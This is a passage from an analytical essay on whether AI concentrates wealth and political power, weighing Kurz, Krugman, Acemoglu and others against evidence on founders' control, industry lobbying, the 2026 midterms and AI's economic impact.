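In the last step, the owners turn wealth into political power. They pay for lobbying and campaigns, and some control what people read. Kurz points out that one billionaire controls Meta and another controls X. *'Capitalism has to become more humane'* (Green, 2026) summarises the book's argument that politicians who rely on the owners' money are unlikely to restrain them. So the laws that protected the original market power stay in place. Workers who lost their livelihoods turn against democracy, which Kurz thinks is how Trump's movement grew.

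Kurz's subtraction is the weakest part of his measurement. He counts only tangible assets as capital, so he treats the rest of a company's value as monopoly wealth, including the value of good software, a well-trained staff and investors' hopes. If investors pay too much for an AI company, its measured monopoly wealth goes up even if it can't overcharge anybody.

One of his figures also looks wrong. On Keen On America's *The Trouble with Trillionaires*, he said billionaires gained $25 trillion between 1980 and 2019, and probably $35 trillion by now. Divided among the 756 American billionaires he counted in 2024, that would be $33 billion each, and very few Americans had that much in 2019. The $25 trillion figure is close to his estimate of all monopoly wealth, much of which belongs to pension funds and ordinary shareholders.

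Market power can also last without the same people keeping it. Kurz found that companies founded after 1973 had created 48.2% of the monopoly wealth in 2019. He replies that when a new monopolist replaces an old one, the economy is as monopolised as before. That's a reasonable answer about the economy, but the old monopolist has still lost its power. He also wrote in 2023 that Microsoft had "nullified" the threat from OpenAI through a $13 billion joint venture. OpenAI has since found other investors and suppliers, so Microsoft seems to have delayed a competitor more than removed it.

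Kurz's remedies apply to both companies and their owners. He wants patent and antitrust reform, a top income tax rate of 65%, a corporate rate of 45%, and guaranteed support for workers who lose their jobs to technology that the government has encouraged. When the host, Andrew Keen, asked whether the billionaires would leave, Kurz said that others would come instead.

### When income moves from workers to owners

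In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that investment in AI can strengthen oligarchy even if AI replaces hardly any workers. Spending on data centres is crowding out house building and manufacturing, and data centres employ very few people for what they cost, so companies need fewer workers than they otherwise would. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth, and perhaps reduce wages, without causing mass unemployment.

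Workers' share of national income would then fall, and the gains would go to owners of capital, which is very unequally distributed. Suppose an economy's total income stays at $100, workers' pay falls 5%, from $60 to $57, and the richest 1% own half of all capital. Their income from capital would rise 7.5%, from $20 to $21.50. Krugman argues that a falling labour share does more political damage when a few people own so much of the capital.

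This is a useful addition to Acemoglu's theory, in which workers lose when machines take over their tasks. But part of Krugman's effect may be temporary. If companies finish building data centres and investors go back to financing houses and factories, demand for workers should recover, unless AI has by then replaced many of them. Krugman also says labour's share of income was falling rapidly before the boom, whereas Cowen thinks it has fallen only a little.

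### How founders stay in charge

An ordinary share carries one vote, so a founder who sells most of the company normally loses control of it. Many technology founders avoid this by creating two classes of shares and keeping the one with extra votes.

Meta's 2025 filings show how well this works. Zuckerberg owned about 136 of every 1,000 Meta shares, and each of his carried ten votes, while the other 864 carried one vote each. He therefore had about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the shares, enough to win even if every other shareholder voted against him.

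A founder whose shares carry ten votes each needs just over 9% of a company's shares for a majority of the votes, if everyone else's shares carry one vote. With 20 votes a share, just under 5% is enough. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, chose 20 votes a share when it went public in 2021, and its insiders were due to hold 53.5% of the votes, according to Michigan Ross, a business school. Almost 30% of the companies that went public in America between 2017 and 2019 had more than one class of shares, and Columbia Law School's blog reports that most of these were technology companies controlled by their founders.

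The law professor Ofer Eldar defends the practice, arguing that without it some founders would refuse to go public, and investors would lose the detailed disclosures that help them judge whether a business is sound (Eldar). He has a point, because a founder can also keep control by staying private, and a private company publishes much less about itself and has no public shareholders to satisfy. Cohen adds that many of the most successful startups never reach the stock market because a larger technology company buys them, which puts them under another founder.

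Pay can also increase a founder's control. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a plan that could give Musk about 12% more of the company if it meets ambitious targets. Musk had asked for around a quarter of the votes, which he said would give him strong influence but still let shareholders fire him.

But many large technology firms aren't controlled by their founders. At Harvard, Cohen listed Apple among the companies whose founders kept most of the votes, but Apple's shares carry one vote each, as do Microsoft's, Amazon's and Nvidia's. The heads of the leading AI labs have even less control. The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* notes that OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, that Amodei owns only a small part of Anthropic, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI work, isn't the most senior person at his company.

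### Has rent replaced profit?

In *Technofeudalism* (2023), Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues that platform owners have moved beyond capitalism because they live mainly on rent, meaning income from controlling access to something, rather than on profit from selling goods in a market. A potter who sells on Amazon has to accept Amazon's rules and hand over part of every sale, much as a medieval peasant gave part of the harvest to a lord. Varoufakis calls such sellers vassals, and he calls people who post and review things without pay "cloud serfs".

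Morozov criticised Zuboff for seeing a new system where there was only capitalism, and he makes a similar objection to Varoufakis's side. He argues that Google spends huge amounts on research, equipment and staff to produce something people want, which a lord living on rent had no need to do. He adds that capitalists have always taken what they could through privilege and state support, as well as earning profits. Janata Weekly's *Power, Control, Inequality and Democracy in the Twenty-First Century* takes a position in between, saying that the pursuit of rent now dominates the pursuit of profit but treating this as a mutation of capitalism.

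Kurz's figures support Morozov's argument. If monopoly profits are about a quarter of corporate income, the other three-quarters still goes to workers and ordinary returns on capital, and the monopoly share was higher in the Gilded Age. An average for all companies could hide a few platforms that do rely on rent, but the AI industry isn't an obvious example, because its largest companies are spending heavily on data centres to keep up with one another.

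If Varoufakis is right, platform owners rank above other capitalists as well as workers, and antitrust law may not help much because there is no market left to repair. If Morozov is right, owners have to keep investing and can still lose to competitors, so banks and shareholders keep some power over even the most famous founders. Today's labs, which compete on price and lose money, are closer to Morozov's description. An AI agent that did most people's shopping would be closer to Varoufakis's, because shops might have no other way to reach customers.

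People on the right also compare technology owners to feudal lords. Joel Kotkin, a columnist for the British magazine spiked, writes in *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) that the people who control a handful of companies are far more powerful than Trump, or any state except China. He likens them to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta. Two months earlier, in *Big Tech Is Building a New Feudalism* (2026), the left-wing columnist Hightower had accused Musk and Bezos of using AI to impose feudal rule.

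Kotkin's evidence is mixed. He says that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. Comparisons like this usually set a company's market value, which reflects all its expected future profits, against what a country produces in one year. Italy also has powers that companies lack, such as taxing and imprisoning people. Kotkin also reports that staff at leading AI companies have given almost ten times as much to Democrats as to Republicans, and he quotes a former business leader who says that chief executives go along because they "fear their employees". If so, chief executives have less power than Kotkin suggests.

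### Do the owners act together?

The owners often fight in public. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman. In the 2024 presidential election, Musk's political committee paid for Trump's ground campaign in swing states, while Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, gave money and time to Kamala Harris, according to WBUR (2024).

Winters thinks oligarchs agree on defending wealth but disagree about much else, and that many stay passive and let others do the defending. In *Oligarchy in the United States?* (2009), Winters and Page argued that oligarchs can prevail without holding office, conspiring or even taking much part in politics. Hoffman fits this account quite well. He supported Harris but publicly hoped she would replace Lina Khan, whose agency was suing Amazon and Meta.

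Such a theory risks being impossible to disprove, because its defenders can treat cooperation among owners as evidence of oligarchy and say that owners who quarrel still agree about the important things. Taxes offer a fairer test, since a serious campaign by many of the richest people for higher taxes on themselves would be evidence against Winters's view. A few, such as Warren Buffett, have called for this. Winters says in FORO that it is "not easy" to find oligarchs in any country who have used their influence to reduce the power of oligarchs. That is probably true, but it is his impression and isn't based on a count.

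The evidence of cooperation on particular laws is better. The political scientist Henry Farrell told the Harvard Kennedy School event that people with cryptocurrency investments came together in an unprecedented way to get a friendly government and Congress. Cohen said the tech oligarchs all seem to know one another and sometimes work together.

Lawsuits between firms are weaker evidence of their independence than they seem. Kurz describes how General Electric and Westinghouse fought fiercely in the late nineteenth century over which kind of electric current to use. Westinghouse won, but the two then agreed to share patents and jointly monopolised the market for half a century.

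On AI policy, the owners' interests differ. Amodei wants to restrict chip exports to China, which would cost Nvidia sales, and a company that gives away open-weight models wants different rules from one that sells access to its own. So it seems reasonable to treat the owners as a group on taxes and property, but as competitors on most questions about AI. Their rivalry gives the public only limited protection, because a founder with 61% of the votes can decide alone what the company will build.

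### Musk and Zuckerberg ahead of Altman and Amodei

A ranking by wealth alone puts Musk first, as the richest person alive, and can place someone who has never worked on AI above the head of a lab. Cohen's definition gives a shorter list that suits AI better. Musk and Zuckerberg are at the top because they have enormous fortunes and control companies that many people depend on, and Google's founders are close behind. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis rank much lower, although Acemoglu and Johnson's theory puts them near the top. Microsoft, which AI Now ranks near the top, almost drops off the list because no single owner controls it.

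The Economist produced a similar ranking when it compared tycoons from 150 years of American technology by their wealth, their control, and the size of their companies. Henry Ford came first, Jeff Bezos fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh, with the three lab leaders in the bottom half. The size score was based partly on the number of employees, which counts against people who run AI labs. Ford needed a huge workforce and had to pay it well enough to keep it. If a lab's models could do as much work as those employees, the person in charge would have fewer people to answer to.

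Winters puts less weight on individuals. He told Democracy Now! that the famous technology billionaires are only the most visible oligarchs, and that in 20 years the names will be different.

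## Does lobbying and election money buy policy?

Kurz, Winters and most other critics of big tech assume that people can turn economic power into political power. The United States in 2025 and 2026 is a good test of this assumption because AI companies and their owners spent record sums on politics while Congress, the president and voters were making decisions about AI.

### Why a few companies can out-organise the public

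Acemoglu and James Robinson put the assumption into a formal model in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). They distinguish de jure power, which the law grants, from de facto power, which people gain through money, organisation or force. A reform that gives more people the vote takes de jure power away from an elite, but it also gives the elite a reason to buy more de facto power, which can offset some or all of the reform.

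In a simplified version, the offset could be complete. Suppose an elite spends s dollars on influence, and the law gives citizens an advantage that would cost d dollars to cancel out. The elite's chance of getting its way depends on s − d. It spends until the extra chance of winning that another dollar would buy is worth less than a dollar. If a reform raises d by $30 million and doesn't change how much the elite gains from winning, the elite does best by spending $30 million more, which restores its original chance of winning. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result a "captured democracy", where elections continue but economic policy favours the elite. The offset fails if overcoming the citizens' advantage would cost the elite more than winning is worth.

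The model depends on elites being better organised than everyone else. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard reason for this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a rule moved $10 billion from the public to five AI companies, each company might gain $2 billion, while each of 250 million people would lose $40. A company should be willing to pay up to $20 million to raise the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. A person who spent an afternoon studying the rule would probably lose more than $40 worth of time, and would save the $40 anyway if other people defeated the rule. Hardly anyone therefore has a reason to hire a lobbyist on the public's behalf, even though the public loses as much as the companies gain.

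The same reasoning suggests that companies are more likely to lose when a question is on the ballot, because voting takes little effort. Opponents also find it easier to organise if the losses fall on a small group, such as the neighbours of a data centre, or if a rich donor pays for the campaign.

### What the industry spent

Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026. Six of the companies employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had already set company lobbying records in 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big tech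 firm.

The labs spend less than this, but their spending is growing faster. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft stayed at around $6.5 million and $5 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier.

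These are tiny amounts for such companies. At the first-quarter rate, the 11 companies and their associations would spend about $80 million a year, while four big tech companies alone planned roughly $650 billion of investment in 2026. If such small sums could buy policy, we might expect companies to spend much more. The political scientists Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder raised this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). They found that about three-quarters of the estimates they reviewed showed no significant effect of campaign contributions on votes in Congress, or an effect in the wrong direction. However, small budgets could also mean that influence costs little because hardly anyone is spending money to oppose the companies.

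Elections have since become much more expensive. In 2010 the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision opened the way for super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI industry's largest super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and raised over $100 million. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Meta has two super PACs of its own, one for California and one for state candidates who share its views.

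Some AI money supports regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, a network of super PACs that favors stricter rules for AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending this money on elections, but that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms at more than $180 million. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it overstates what the industry spent to prevent regulation.

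Technology companies and their leaders have also helped pay for President Trump's celebrations and building projects. His 2025 inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. According to Transformer, Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Sam Altman and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, each gave $1 million, together only about 3% of the fund. Technology companies and executives later promised over $126 million of the $333 million raised for a White House ballroom, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Is the Biggest Bankroller of Trump’s Ballroom* (2026), which relies on a Washington Post investigation.

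### The fight over state AI laws

Many AI companies wanted above all to stop states from regulating them. They preferred one federal law to 50 different state laws, and a group funded by Meta added that such a patchwork would help China.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Opposition was a little weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, who had promoted the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to it. They were few, well organised and stood to lose some of their own power, so they didn't have the public's usual difficulty in acting together. The industry was divided too, since Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. Its supporters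 tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

Trump then bypassed Congress in December 2025 by signing Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes the order as going against the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected the order's supporters to begin 2026 with one more push to override the states.

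Efforts to override state AI laws hadn't succeeded by December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though Congress might add a federal standard.

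The companies that wanted to block state laws got an order from the president but failed in Congress for a year and a half. They still gained from the stalemate, because Congress also passed none of these three proposals.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Hashim (2026) says in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups did poorly and pro-safety groups "won big". Hashim writes for Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on catastrophic risks, so the claim is worth checking against Gage's list of races.

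| Groups | Where their money came from | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races, all with Republicans; won in safe seats and with a Democrat in Florida |
| Public First | Amodei and Anthropic researchers, among others | All four Democrats on Gage's list won; four of the five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

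Party explains most of these results. Public First backed candidates from both parties, and nearly all of its Democrats won while nearly all of its Republicans lost. In the Florida race, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Nine of the ten defeated candidates in the last row were Republicans, in a terrible year for their party. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, so the national swing doesn't help explain his defeat.

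The industry's super PACs also spent less than their opponents. Gage puts their spending on federal races at $27.9 million, compared with $44.4 million for the pro-safety and populist groups. The side with more money won, which is consistent with the view that money buys elections. Some of that side's money came from the AI industry, so the election was partly a contest between technology donors.

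The industry's decision to hold back in the general election is better evidence that money has limits. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. But by Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Dayen (2026) argues in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that the industry's richest donors held back because their money might hurt the candidates who received it.

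The groups' advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that one ad praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Donors who fund both are presumably less interested in changing voters' minds about AI than in winning the gratitude of members of Congress. They may also want to frighten other politicians. According to Sledge, the cryptocurrency industry built up a huge fund in 2024 to punish candidates who supported regulation, and AI donors copied the method. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI donors' fund after November.

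Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Hashim thinks it decided only some local races and ballot measures, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a voter can name many major factors.

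AI companies lost much more clearly over data centres. Voters went against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, including almost 20 in Ohio. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. These votes fit Olson's reasoning well, because a data centre's neighbours bear the noise and disruption, already know about it, and can decide directly through a ballot measure instead of persuading a legislature.

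### The bills waiting for the next Congress

The three proposals in Congress differ a lot in strength. According to Transformer, the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

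Hashim expects that in early 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. If Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump would also have to sign the bill. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to act. But many kinds of Democrat won, and in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect them to divide over what to do. If they do, lobbyists may only need to keep them from agreeing.

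### Why spending doesn't prove influence

Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them. If a super PAC supports 50 lawmakers who have always opposed regulation, and all 50 vote against a regulatory bill, the money may not have changed any votes. Spending can also rise because an industry is in trouble. POGO's researchers found that lobbying by AI companies rose sharply as both parties became more critical of them.

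Public Citizen's *Corporations Benefiting From Enforcement Rollback Funnelled $200M+ to Trump-Aligned SuperPAC* (2026) reports that companies that gave $210.5 million benefited when the Trump administration cancelled enforcement actions. This looks bad, but we would need to know how often officials dropped similar cases against companies that gave nothing. If they dropped 60% of cases in both groups, the gifts probably made little difference. Some donors also didn't get what they wanted. Alphabet and Meta both gave to Trump's inauguration fund, but in early 2026 his administration appealed the court rulings that had gone easy on Google and cleared Meta.

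Dayen's example is more persuasive. In September 2026, Trump invited technology executives to a lunch at the White House, which led to a voluntary safety agreement that gives the government no role. Public Citizen had counted $227 million in payments from these executives, their families and their companies to Trump's campaigns, projects and legal settlements. Zuckerberg, who accounted for $23 million, devised much of the agreement with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who accounted for $1 million. Companies don't normally get to write the rules that apply to them, even voluntary ones. But Musk accounted for $105 million, so the size of the payments doesn't explain who devised the agreement. Trump might have listened to the heads of Meta and Nvidia even if they had given nothing.

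An experiment by Kalla and Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), avoids the problem that donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, all of whom were campaign donors, but told only a random selection of the offices that they were donors. Senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. So giving money does get people access to senior officials, although the experiment didn't test whether it changed anyone's vote.

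In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the most famous study of the wider question, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with government decisions on 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002. Once they accounted for what affluent people and organised interest groups wanted, average citizens' views had almost no separate effect on those decisions.

Critics have weakened this result considerably. Bashir (2015) showed that the statistical method could miss real influence by average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that affluent and middle-income people agreed on about nine-tenths of the proposals, and that when they disagreed, the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. The affluent people in the data were also at the 90th percentile of income, far below tech owners such as Zuckerberg. Gilens and Page could reply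 that people who get what they want only because richer people also want it have little power of their own. Their finding about interest groups, which is more relevant to AI companies, also doesn't depend on comparing income groups.

Judging an industry's influence only by votes and laws can understate it as well as overstate it. The industry's greatest success may be keeping a bill from being introduced at all, because lawmakers expect it to fail or fear an expensive campaign against them. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, so these concerns did not stop them from proposing AI legislation altogether. But some of those bills may be weaker than their sponsors wanted, and a researcher would need drafts, emails or frank interviews to find out.

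### Influence over what lawmakers believe

Companies can also influence policy without campaign donations, by shaping how officials understand AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry. Leach describes how participants' stories about AI made some kinds of regulation look sensible and others look unworkable or even anti-American. This is close to Acemoglu and Johnson's idea of a vision oligarchy.

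We can't tell from the testimony what the senators would have done if they had heard from other witnesses. In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed requiring developers of advanced models to get a licence, which would have been stricter than anything Congress has passed since. Some critics would still call that capture, because Altman had asked the same senators for licensing, which could have favoured established companies. But if strict rules and no rules both count as capture, almost no outcome could be evidence against capture.

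Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed impressions rather than measurements, but they suggest that totals for lobbying and election spending leave out much of the influence experts worry about.

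### The railway comparison

Zuckerman's *AI's railroad to corruption* compares AI with the American railways of the Gilded Age. The United States spent 2.24% of its GDP a year on railways between 1870 and 1890. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that spending on data centres will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. In the railway age, industrialists formed alliances called trusts to charge monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians to ignore this. Zuckerman fears that AI's huge cost will again concentrate wealth, and then political power, in a few hands.

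The railways are a good example of what Acemoglu and Robinson describe, since elections continued while industrialists bought much of what they wanted. But the size of an investment is a poor guide to its owners' political power, and the AI figure is partly a forecast. Zuckerman also notes that reformers later introduced the secret ballot and ballot initiatives, although this took decades. In November 2026, voters used ballot measures to stop data centres, which has already made the AI forecast less likely to come true.

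### How much lobbying can explain

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that money gets AI companies access to almost any official and probably some favours from a president who welcomes gifts. It may also help them delay legislation, but it didn't get them the federal law they most wanted, because state officials and voters were paying attention. They probably have more influence over issues few people follow, such as the terms of government contracts or which enforcement cases to drop. That is enough to make concentrated wealth a political danger, but Kurz's inference from wealth to political power is much less reliable than his inference from market power to wealth.

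The new Congress should provide better evidence. The case that money buys policy would be much stronger if a popular bill lost its testing requirements after private meetings with companies, especially if the new wording matched the companies' drafts. It would be weaker if Congress passed compulsory testing over the leading labs' opposition and Trump signed it. Researchers could also compare how officials treat companies that donated with how they treat similar companies that didn't, which would show more than another total of industry spending.

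## Does the ranking depend on AI being overrated?

Many critics who see technology firms as the main concentrators of AI power also doubt that AI is, or soon will be, transformative. That doubt makes their ranking easier to defend. A head of government can't replace soldiers with AI that barely works, but a company can still sell it, and an employer can still use it to watch staff. If the ranking depends on that doubt, AI's progress in 2026 weakens the case for the ranking.

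### What the critics doubted, and when

*Artificial Power*, published by the AI Now Institute in June 2025, was the most dismissive of AI. It said that profitable uses of AI did not exist and were not "even on the horizon". The report called the AI boom a bubble, pointing out that OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion. It also described hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, as an intractable problem.

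But they said their argument about power held "whether or not the technology even works well". That is coherent, because a faulty system for checking benefit claims still gives an agency power over people who can't appeal. The bubble claim is harder to reconcile with their argument, because companies that depend on a bubble could lose their power when it bursts. The researchers accept this, describing the industry's power as "vastly inflated" as well as growing.

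Acemoglu's doubts were narrower, and they shifted as AI improved. In *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (Oman Observer, 2024), he wrote that it seemed "highly unlikely" that we were on the path to AGI. In June 2026 he still expected AI to raise productivity by only about 0.55% over a decade, and he said truly huge gains would need "something close to AGI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*).

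A month later, *AI’s Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported that Acemoglu rejected Amodei's forecast that AI agents would do 40 or 50% of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, but thought AI could "definitely" do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. By August he was telling Lichtenberg that people who still saw AI as a "stochastic parrot", a machine that produces plausible words without any real ability, were in denial. But he still saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

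Acemoglu and Kurz also signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which says AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists Krugman as another signatory. The word "may" doesn't commit them to much, but Kurz complained to Guggenheim that the statement was too weak, and said companies should design AI to help workers instead of replacing them. His worry about who controls AI evidently doesn't depend on AI being overrated.

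### Where the 0.55% comes from

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy saves 0.1%. Economists call this result Hulten's theorem. The steps are roughly these:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for about a quarter of those tasks within ten years, or 5% of the total.
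3. Early studies suggest a saving of 27% on labour, which makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by about 15%.
4. Those studies looked mostly at easy tasks. Allowing for harder ones reduces the average saving to about 11%.
5. The gain is therefore 5% × 11% = 0.55%.

Larger inputs give very different answers.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
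|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 5% | 11% | 0.55% |
| Twice as many tasks | 10% | 11% | 1.1% |
| All exposed tasks, much faster workers | 19.9% | 36% | 7.2% |
| Half of all tasks at half the cost | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The second row uses the 10% figure that Acemoglu mentioned in July 2026, but he was talking about what AI could do, which may be more than companies would find profitable.

The third row adapts an experiment by Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of 13 models. AI raised their base pay per minute, a measure of speed, by 81%, and each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by another 8%. Merali projects from this that workers will be 175% more productive on average over the next decade, and puts that number into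 Acemoglu's formula to get a gain of about 20%. But the input to the formula should be a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who is 175% more productive finishes a job in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost, or 36% of the total cost. This correction reduces the gain to 7.2%, still 13 times Acemoglu's estimate.

The last row is an invented example, and it applies a formula meant for small changes to a large one. If half of all costs fell by half, the economy could make the same things with 25% fewer resources, and using the spare resources to make more would raise output by a third.

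The formula also covers only savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that it leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, such as faster research, which could double the rate of productivity growth. This objection looks stronger now that AI systems are making discoveries. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in June that the best route to large gains is AI that lets people do things they couldn't do before.

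Even if Acemoglu's estimate is right, companies could gain a lot of power. Suppose an economy spends $100, including $5 on tasks that AI affects, and $2.85 of that $5 goes to workers. AI then replaces all of those workers and cuts the cost of the tasks by 11%. The economy saves only $0.55, but $2.30 that used to go to workers now goes to whoever supplies the AI. Because this transfer is about four times the productivity gain, Acemoglu can expect little growth and still fear the companies without contradicting himself.

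### Capability, profit and growth in late 2026

AI can be very capable without making a profit for its developers, and it can be both capable and profitable without making the whole economy grow much faster. The critics' doubts about capability, profit and growth have not proved equally accurate.

The doubts about capability have held up worst. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%. The agent still fell short on most projects, but a freelancer could reasonably find that score worrying.

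AI has also proved some famous conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*), and the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months. These results don't show that AI matches people at most cognitive work, but "highly unlikely" is no longer a good description of the chance that we are on the path to AGI.

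Profit is harder to judge, partly because AI Now's claim could be about AI's uses or about the labs' overall finances. A hypothetical lab might have $20 billion in revenue and spend $8 billion running its models and $22 billion on research and training. It would make money on its sales but lose $10 billion overall. So AI can have profitable uses while the labs lose money.

AI Now's claim was doubtful even in 2025 if we read it as a claim about AI's uses. *Artificial Power* mentions that Meta was investing heavily in AI for advertising, its main business. Since then, customers have spent enough on Anthropic's models to put it among the ten largest cloud providers by revenue, and OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That is good evidence that people find AI useful, and in Anthropic's case that many will pay for it. But revenue and user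 numbers can't show that either lab earns enough to cover the cost of its next model.

The evidence on jobs and output is mixed, which fits Acemoglu's view better. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. American unemployment was only 4.0% in November.

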